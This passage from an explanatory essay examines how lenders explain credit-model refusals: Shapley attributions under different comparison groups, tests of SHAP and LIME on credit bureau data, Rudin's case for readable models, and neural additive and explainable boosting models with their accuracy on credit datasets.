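An input gets nothing if the two applicants have the same value for it, however much it raises the score. Here are the results for the example applicant, who has L = U = H = 1 and scores 0.70, assuming that L and U are independent and each equals 1 for half of all applicants:

| Comparison | Its average score | Late payment | Utilisation |
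|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible applicant (L = 0, U = 0) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| All applicants | 0.325 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Everyone approved, with a cutoff of 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Approved applicants closest to a cutoff of 0.40 (L = 1, U = 0) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Approved applicants closest to a cutoff of 0.25 (L = 0, U = 1) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |

The late payment comes first in most rows, but it drops out when the applicant is compared with people who narrowly passed at a cutoff of 0.40. If the lender tightens its cutoff to 0.25, the late payment becomes the only reason, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. The commentary's two methods therefore give different results here. Comparing with the best achievable score does not depend on the cutoff, which is part of its appeal to lenders, according to FinRegLab.

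The most useful comparison depends on what the applicant wants to do with the notice. Someone planning to reapply may learn most from a comparison with people who narrowly passed, because it shows the differences that kept the applicant from approval. But it leaves out anything the applicant has in common with those people. Suppose the late payment is a recording error. Correcting it would lower the score to 0.20 and reverse the refusal, but a notice based on approved applicants who had also paid late would mention only utilisation, so the applicant would have no reason to look for the error.

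A comparison with the best possible applicant would reveal both problems, but in a model with hundreds of inputs it may fill the list with shortcomings that most approved borrowers share. A broad sample of approved applicants seems the best compromise for a short notice, since both reasons appear and neither depends on one unusual reference. The lender should settle on one comparison group in advance, because choosing case by case would make it easy to leave out an awkward reason.

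Some lenders may choose a reference without noticing, because many SHAP tools by default compare each applicant with a random sample of the data used to develop the model. Banks with neural networks tend to use integrated gradients, which require an explicit reference.

### Baseline Shapley on a neural network

Nair and colleagues, who worked at Wells Fargo, tried their method on a neural network with ten inputs, trained on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. Applicants were refused if their predicted chance of default exceeded 25%. For the reference point, Nair and colleagues set each input to its 75th percentile, which gave a predicted chance of default of 1.6%. The calculation needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 model evaluations per applicant, and they consider it practical for up to about 20 inputs.

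They grouped highly correlated inputs and replaced each group as a whole. These are the contributions to two refused applicants' log odds of default:

| Group of inputs | Applicant with 29% risk | Applicant with 86% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Delinquencies and amounts past due | 0 | 4.48 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilisation | 0.02 | −0.02 |
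| Total gap | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The first applicant's notice would start with the age of the credit history and the number of inquiries, and the second applicant's would start with delinquencies and the age of the credit history.

Grouping also changed the value of an input outside the groups. For the riskier applicant, credit age contributed 1.57 when Nair and colleagues treated all ten inputs separately and 1.79 after grouping. A lender should merge inputs before dropping the ones that lowered the score. For the same applicant, average card balance contributed +0.03 and total balance −0.20 when treated separately. A lender that dropped the negative value first would count balances as a small reason for refusal, although together they helped the applicant.

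The reference is a weak point of this example. It takes a percentile of each input separately, which can describe a person who does not exist, and it represents a far safer applicant than the lender requires. Nair and colleagues mention two alternatives: the nearest point to the applicant that the lender would approve, and the nearest such point that the applicant could reach by changing only what they can influence. Both are counterfactual explanations used as references. They are more useful to the applicant, but they differ from person to person, which makes the lender's method harder to explain. They also depend on the boundary between approval and refusal, which is itself an estimate.

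### How often the comparison changes the leading reason

Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect of the comparison group in a simulation where they knew the true risk formula. They generated five sets of 300,000 credit records, trained boosted trees to predict default, and set the cutoff to refuse the riskiest 20%. For 400 refused applicants in each set, they computed baseline Shapley values against 50 approved applicants with scores close to the cutoff.

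Replacing the trained model with the true formula, with the same comparisons, changed the leading reason for 6.8% of applicants. The choice of comparison group mattered more. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the 50 random approved applicants with the 50 most similar to the refused applicant, judged by how often the trees grouped them together, the leading reason changed for 32%. Both groups came from the same narrow band of scores, so a rule that only requires comparison with people near the passing score does not fully determine the leading reason.

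They describe one applicant in detail, chosen because the change was especially large. This person had one seriously delinquent account and was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit:

| | Random approved applicants | Most similar approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a past-due account | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
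| Contribution of the age of the credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The similar applicants also had delinquencies, so delinquency explains less of the difference and card debt explains more. The same happened in the credit model when the approved applicant had also paid late.

Sudjianto and Burakov also computed what they call conditional weight of evidence, which measures how much each part of the record adds to what is known about default once the rest is known. For example, if learning someone's card debt raises their estimated risk of default from 10% to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 and the weight of evidence is log(2.25) = 0.81. For the applicant in the table, the weight was 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit. This measure does not need a group of approved applicants. However, Sudjianto and Burakov stress that it is not a reason for the refusal, because it describes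 what the data show about default, while a reason has to explain the score that the lender's model gave.

### Testing the tools on real credit records

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a collaboration between Stanford and FinRegLab, reports what is probably the largest public test of explanation tools in lending. The test used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and covered 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default exceeded 10%. Five companies' tools and four open-source versions each named four inputs as the drivers of each refusal. The models ranged from a logistic regression with few inputs to boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds.

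Nobody knows the true drivers in real data, so Blattner and Spiess ran two indirect tests. The first finds another applicant with similar values on the four named inputs and checks whether the model accepts that person. If the four inputs really account for the refusal, it should rarely do so. The second changes the four inputs, mostly in the applicant's favour, and checks how far the predicted risk falls and whether the refusal becomes an approval. The table gives the average for each type of tool:

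| How the tool chose the four inputs | Complex models: similar applicants accepted | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: similar applicants accepted | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

SHAP did far better than LIME on the complex models, where LIME was barely better than chance. LIME reversed more refusals than SHAP on the logistic regression, perhaps because LIME's linear approximation suits that model.

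Some of SHAP's advantage comes from how the tools treated the sign of the attributions. Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their values, ignoring the sign, so they could name an input that had helped the applicant. With those tools, the complex models accepted 15–24% of similar applicants, compared with 3–6% for the tools that used only positive values. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, so the comparison between SHAP and LIME is not entirely fair. A lender can easily avoid this mistake with either method by using only positive values.

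The first test also misses an error when H always equals U. A tool that wrongly names H will then find the same similar applicants as a tool that names U, and it will pass. The second test catches the error because changing H does not affect the credit model's score. Blattner and Spiess could not test the step from inputs to reason codes because the input names were masked, so their results cover only the first half of the procedure.

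FinRegLab's 2026 framework adapts the second test to whole reasons. For each reason, the lender replaces all the related inputs with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant, then checks that the score improves and that the reason drops down the list. The change in the score is more informative than the drop in rank, which is weak evidence because a Shapley method attributes little or nothing to inputs that match the comparison group, whether or not they mattered.

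FinRegLab also suggests testing reasons left off the list to see whether any would have improved the score more. In the credit model, this test would show that a notice based on approved late payers omits the late payment. Removing the late payment lowers the score by 0.50, while lowering utilisation, which the notice does list, reduces it by only 0.40.

### Whether the reasons survive retraining

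Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation gives a rough idea of how much reasons might change when a lender retrains its model. If two models each matched the true formula's leading reason for 93.2% of the same group of applicants, they would agree with each other for at least 86.4%. This is encouraging, but the estimate applies to boosted trees trained on 100,000 records, with fixed comparison groups. It also covers only the leading reason. The fourth reason is likely to be less stable because contributions that far down the list are smaller and closer together.

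Grouping related inputs should make the reasons given for a refusal more consistent. Blattner and Spiess found that in complex models the better tools often disagreed about individual inputs, such as whether mortgage payments 30, 60 or 90 days late had led to a refusal. Most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers counted related inputs as one. Similarly, retraining can move weight from one delinquency measure to another without changing the reason in the notice.

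It does not help when the interchangeable inputs have different meanings. If retraining replaced the credit model with its twin that uses H, the stated reason would change from "high card utilisation" to "short credit history". Each reason would be correct for the model in use at the time.

### True reasons that do not tell the applicant what to change

Some reasons leave the applicant nothing to do but wait. A bankruptcy stays on a credit report for years, and nobody can quickly lengthen a credit history. FinRegLab notes that such a reason can still help the applicant spot an error.

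Other reasons leave it unclear whether a value was too high or too low. Sudjianto and Burakov's applicant had an oldest account of more than 24 years, yet the age of the credit file was the second-largest reason for the refusal when the applicant was compared with the random approved applicants. In their simulated population, newer files carry less risk at high utilisation, so the long history counted against this person. Anyone who read "length of credit history" in a notice would assume that their history was too short. Real models can have similar reversals. FinRegLab gives the example of models that treat both very low and very high credit use as risky, so "credit usage too high" would be false for some applicants. A lender can add "too high" or "too low" to its reason codes, but must then check which applies to each person.

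The size of a feature's contribution is also a poor guide to how much it has to change for approval. Nair and colleagues' first applicant had a predicted risk of 29%, and the cutoff was 25%. In log odds, the applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the attributions covered a gap of 3.24 between the applicant and a much safer reference. Credit age contributed the most, at 1.93. Three recent inquiries contributed about 1.0, and the model's response to inquiries was close to linear, so one fewer inquiry would probably have been enough for approval. The notice would list credit age first, although the applicant cannot change it, and would not show how close the decision was.

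In Blattner and Spiess's test, changing the four inputs named by the best tool reversed only 15% of refusals by the complex models. Many of the refused applicants were probably far from the cutoff, and each input has a small effect when a model uses hundreds. The test also changed only those four inputs, whereas someone who stops missing payments would improve several related inputs at once.

Blattner and Spiess then asked companies directly for changes that could get each applicant approved within a year. For the complex models, the proposed changes often failed unless they involved many inputs or were unrealistically large. A proposal that works in the model may still not work in practice. An applicant told to reduce card balances might pay them off with a personal loan, and the new debt could cancel much of the improvement in the score. Advice can also be too specific. FinRegLab points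 out that someone told about late mortgage payments might put the mortgage first and fall behind on other debts, which could damage the score just as much.

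## Networks built so that each input's effect can be read

All these difficulties arise because the lender explains a model after training it. It can instead train a model whose formula people can read directly.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use them because explanations of a black box misrepresent it in some cases, and because readable models are usually just as accurate on tables of meaningful inputs.

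The reason for the first premise is that an explanation matching the model everywhere would itself be a readable model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are. It can also match the model's outputs while relying on a different input, as the credit model's twin does on the lender's records by using H instead of U.

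This is a fair criticism of explanations that try to replace the model, such as LIME's linear approximation. It does not apply to a narrower statement such as "without the late payment, the score would be 0.50 lower", which is exactly true of the credit model. Exact Shapley values are also true statements about a model, but they leave out too much, which Rudin raises as a separate objection.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that even approximate explanations can be useful. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they could see which parts of the image had influenced the system. It acknowledges that explanations made such teams perform worse in some other studies. The argument applies better to medicine than to lending, because a refusal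 notice has to give true reasons whether or not they improve anyone's decisions.

Rudin supports the second premise with work such as predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. The accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models helped the team find and correct faults in the data, which improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. In criminal justice, three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. Having more inputs also makes data entry errors more likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain an error.

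Credit data give this premise less support. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a benchmark of 41 classification methods in which ensembles consistently gained 3–5 AUC points. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) calls the advantage of tree ensembles over logistic regression "material but not overwhelming", though logistic regression is only the simplest readable model.

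Rudin considers a ban on black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, and mentions credit scoring as a possible case. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, predicts that the ban would leave few if any black boxes in such decisions.

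*No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, which would make a ban hard to enforce. For example, a logistic regression with 200 overlapping inputs may be called interpretable even though it isn't readable in practice. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. A similar argument applies to lending, because a less accurate model may refuse more people who would have repaid. Rudin's ban would allow the black box in that case, since no readable model would match its accuracy. The size of the accuracy gap therefore matters very much, and depends on how flexible a readable model can be.

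### One small network per input

A neural additive model gives each input a small network of its own and adds up the outputs:

log odds = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here β is a constant, and training adjusts all the small networks together. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) points out that plotting each f as a curve shows exactly how the model makes its predictions.

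Adding up a separate curve for each input removes most of the difficulties of attribution. There are no joint effects to divide, so an input's marginal SHAP value, measured in log odds, is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. The curve also shows what would happen at other values. If risk peaks at 80% credit utilisation, an applicant at 90% can see that using slightly less would make the score worse. Log odds are less intuitive than probabilities, since a rise of 0.5 turns a 10% risk into 15% but a 50% risk into 62%.

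Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth curves and can miss sudden jumps. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed a hidden unit that multiplies its input by e^w instead of w, so a weight of 4 gives a slope of about 55. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) report in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that later work found standard units seem to do better in practice.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the model on predicting credit scores in a FICO dataset. The root mean squared error was 4.34 for linear regression, 3.49 for the additive model and 3.32 for an unrestricted network. The additive model, which allows nonlinear effects but no interactions between inputs, therefore achieved about 83% of the unrestricted network's improvement over linear regression.

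### Adding pairs of inputs

The example credit model does not fit this form because of its 0.30LU term. If L and U are independent and each equals 1 for half of the applicants, the best additive approximation is 0.025 + 0.35L + 0.25U, which is off by 0.075 for every applicant. With a cutoff of 0.25, a lender using this approximation would refuse applicants whose only problem is high utilisation, because it gives them 0.275 instead of 0.20.

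The solution is to add a term for each pair of inputs:

f(x) = β + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ_{i<j} fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The credit model has exactly this form, with β = 0.10, f_L = 0.20L, f_U = 0.10U, f_LU = 0.30LU and zero for every term containing H. A small network with two inputs can compute the pair term f_LU, and a heat map can display it.

Pair terms also make the single curves ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues explain that a pair term can absorb the effects of its two inputs. Here it could be 0.20L + 0.10U + 0.30LU, which would leave the curves for L and U flat without changing any score. The usual remedy is to require each term to average to zero over each of its inputs. The credit model then becomes

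f = 0.325 + 0.35(L − ½) + 0.25(U − ½) + 0.30(L − ½)(U − ½)

The effect of a late payment is now 0.35 instead of 0.20, although the model is the same. The difference again comes from the choice of baseline, since 0.20 is the effect at low utilisation and 0.35 is the average effect across applicants. A lender that publishes such curves has to state which baseline it uses.

A pair term can also be readable but implausible. In a model of LendingClub loans, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, found a pair term that assigned more risk to people with high incomes and small loans than to people with low incomes and large ones, although the separate curves for income and loan amount made sense. Because the problem was visible, a lender could remove the term and check whether accuracy fell.

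### Learning which curves and pairs to keep

A table with 500 inputs has 124,750 pairs of inputs, so a model with a small network for each input and each pair has about 850 million parameters. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* that such models ran out of memory above 100 inputs, even on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes.

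They solve this by fixing the number of curves and pair terms in advance and letting training choose the inputs. Each curve has a trainable score for every input. The scores are divided by a temperature, and a function called entmax then turns them into weights that add up to 1. The curve's network receives the weighted mixture of inputs. The temperature falls from 1 to 0.01 over the first 4,000 training steps, which exaggerates the differences between scores. If two inputs score 1.0 and 0.9, their weights are 54% and 46% at the start, but 100% and 0% once the temperature reaches 0.05. The curve then depends on one input, so people can read it. A pair term selects two inputs in the same way.

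For 500 inputs, a version with 500 curves and 500 pair terms needs 7.5 million parameters. Kishimoto and colleagues also built a more compact kind, the basis model, in which all curves are weighted sums of the outputs of one shared network. They tested both kinds on six datasets with 561 to 5,000 inputs, none of them about credit. These are the test accuracies, in percent, for the versions with separate networks:

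| Dataset | Logistic regression | Additive, all inputs | Additive, 500 curves | 500 curves and 500 pairs | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR (phone sensors) | 98.2 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| ISOLET (spoken letters) | 95.8 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 95.7 |
| F-MNIST (clothing images) | 84.7 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 89.8 |
| Epsilon | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 88.4 |
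| Guillermo | 72.0 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 82.0 |
| Gisette (digits) | 97.9 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 96.1 | 97.3 | 97.1 |

Pairs helped most on the clothing images and Guillermo, while logistic regression was best on two datasets. When the model could keep only 50 inputs, choosing them during training was also much better than using a filter first, though the filter did better on Guillermo. On the clothing images, accuracy was 82% with trained selection and 57% with the 50 inputs that had the highest mutual information with the outcome, probably because many of those were neighbouring pixels with the same information.

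However, 1,000 plots are too many to read. The version with 50 curves and 50 pairs is more manageable. It lost 0.4 to 3.2 points on five of the datasets and gained half a point on Gisette. Kishimoto and colleagues say the method's advantages fade below 100 inputs, so it suits a lender with 2,000 inputs better than one with 20.

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, instead starts from how much a reviewer can check. The model is a logistic regression, not a neural network. Its terms can be original inputs, patterns such as "recent late payment and utilisation above 80%", or, in one version, simple combinations of two inputs such as their product. The user sets a limit on the number of terms of each kind. To find promising pairs, the method divides each input into four bins and computes

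I(x₁, x₂; y) − I(x₁; y) − I(x₂; y)

where I is mutual information with the outcome y. For XOR this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, the highest possible value, while for two copies of the same informative input it is negative.

Across 40 datasets, the two versions had average AUCs of 0.905 and 0.911 with about 120 terms. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves and pair terms from small decision trees, reached 0.919 with 3,273 components. These counts exaggerate the difference in readability because they include every cell of the EBM's lookup tables, while a reviewer would look at a few dozen plots. The budgeted model did best on the kind of data it was designed for. On artificial data with two interacting pairs hidden among 100 inputs, the version with products reached 0.960, against 0.881 for XGBoost.

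### Choosing inputs that people understand

A short formula is still unclear if people don't know what its inputs mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood each input in two datasets, one on customers leaving a phone company and one on smoking. Choosing the five best-understood inputs from the ten most predictive, instead of the five most predictive, lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points in three of four comparisons and raised it by 0.2 points in the other.

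The ratings came from only 54 people, who were not chosen from the intended audience, and nobody has yet tested whether the resulting explanations are easier to understand. The least understood input in the smoking data was "hearing (left)", probably because people did not know the measurement scale. In such cases, explaining the scale would be better than dropping the input. The approach could still suit lenders, since an applicant who does not know what "revolving utilisation" means can make little use of it as a reason for refusal.

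### Correlated inputs blur the curves

Redundant inputs remain a problem in an additive model. If H always equals U, the term 0.10U could also be written as 0.05U + 0.05H, or as 1.10U − 1.00H, which makes a short history appear to lower the risk greatly. All three give the same scores on the lender's records. Statisticians call this redundancy concurvity when it involves curves instead of straight lines.

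*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty on correlations between the outputs of the curves. This discourages large effects that cancel out, with little loss of accuracy. When inputs are exact copies of each other, the penalty leads the model to use only one of them, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the choice is arbitrary. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with seven inputs, a model with the three inputs that directly affected the outcome had an error of 0.528. Replacing one of these with an input that only correlated with it raised the error only slightly, to 0.539, but the plots then attribute its effect to the replacement.

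Each plot still exactly describes its own model, so the lender can use it to give true reasons for a refusal. It is much weaker evidence about what causes default. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) reports that four different ways of fitting additive models produced closely matching curves, but that strongly correlated inputs leave the curves ambiguous. A lender can check for this ambiguity by training several models and plotting their curves together, as Agarwal and colleagues do.

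### The accuracy gap in credit data

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Given a random defaulter and a random borrower who repaid, logistic regression ranked the defaulter as riskier 73% of the time (AUC 0.734) and a neural network did so 79% of the time (AUC 0.792).

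If the scores of defaulters and of other borrowers followed bell curves of equal width, a lender that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants would turn away about 45% of the defaulters using logistic regression and 53% using the network. Out of 10,000 applications, it would make 8,000 loans with either model, but about 840 would default with logistic regression and 710 with the network.

The network also widened the gap in approval rates between groups, which shows that a readable formula does not guarantee equal treatment. The disparate-impact ratio, a disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by that of other applicants, was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the network. Training the network to reduce this disparity raised the ratio to 0.84, and its AUC of 0.765 was still higher than that of logistic regression.

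These 5.8 AUC points are not the price of readability, though, because logistic regression can neither bend nor include interactions unless someone adds them by hand. Schwartz and colleagues and Krishnamoorthy included EBMs, which can do both:

| Credit dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost | Budgeted model (patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 | – |
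| Credit card default | – | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.772 |
| FICO home equity credit | – | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.899 |
| German credit | – | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.781 |
| Australian credit | – | 0.938 | 0.935 | 0.930 |

The EBM essentially matched XGBoost on all five datasets. The German and Australian datasets have only 1,000 and 690 rows, so small differences on them mean little, but the other three are larger. On the LendingClub data, using ten of the 87 inputs gave nearly the same accuracy as using all of them. Strictly limiting the number of terms caused a larger loss, 2.5 points on the home equity data.

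Rudin's second premise is therefore well supported on these public datasets, if "readable" includes additive models with pairs. It is less certain for large lenders, whose data may contain more interactions. Neither comparison includes the tabular foundation models that now lead on credit data. Each lender could find out whether the premise holds for its own data by following Rudin's weaker proposal, which is to train an additive model with pairs on the same records as the network and report both results. Under the assumptions above, each AUC point corresponds to roughly 20 defaults per 10,000 applications, which the lender can weigh against the cost of explaining and checking the network.
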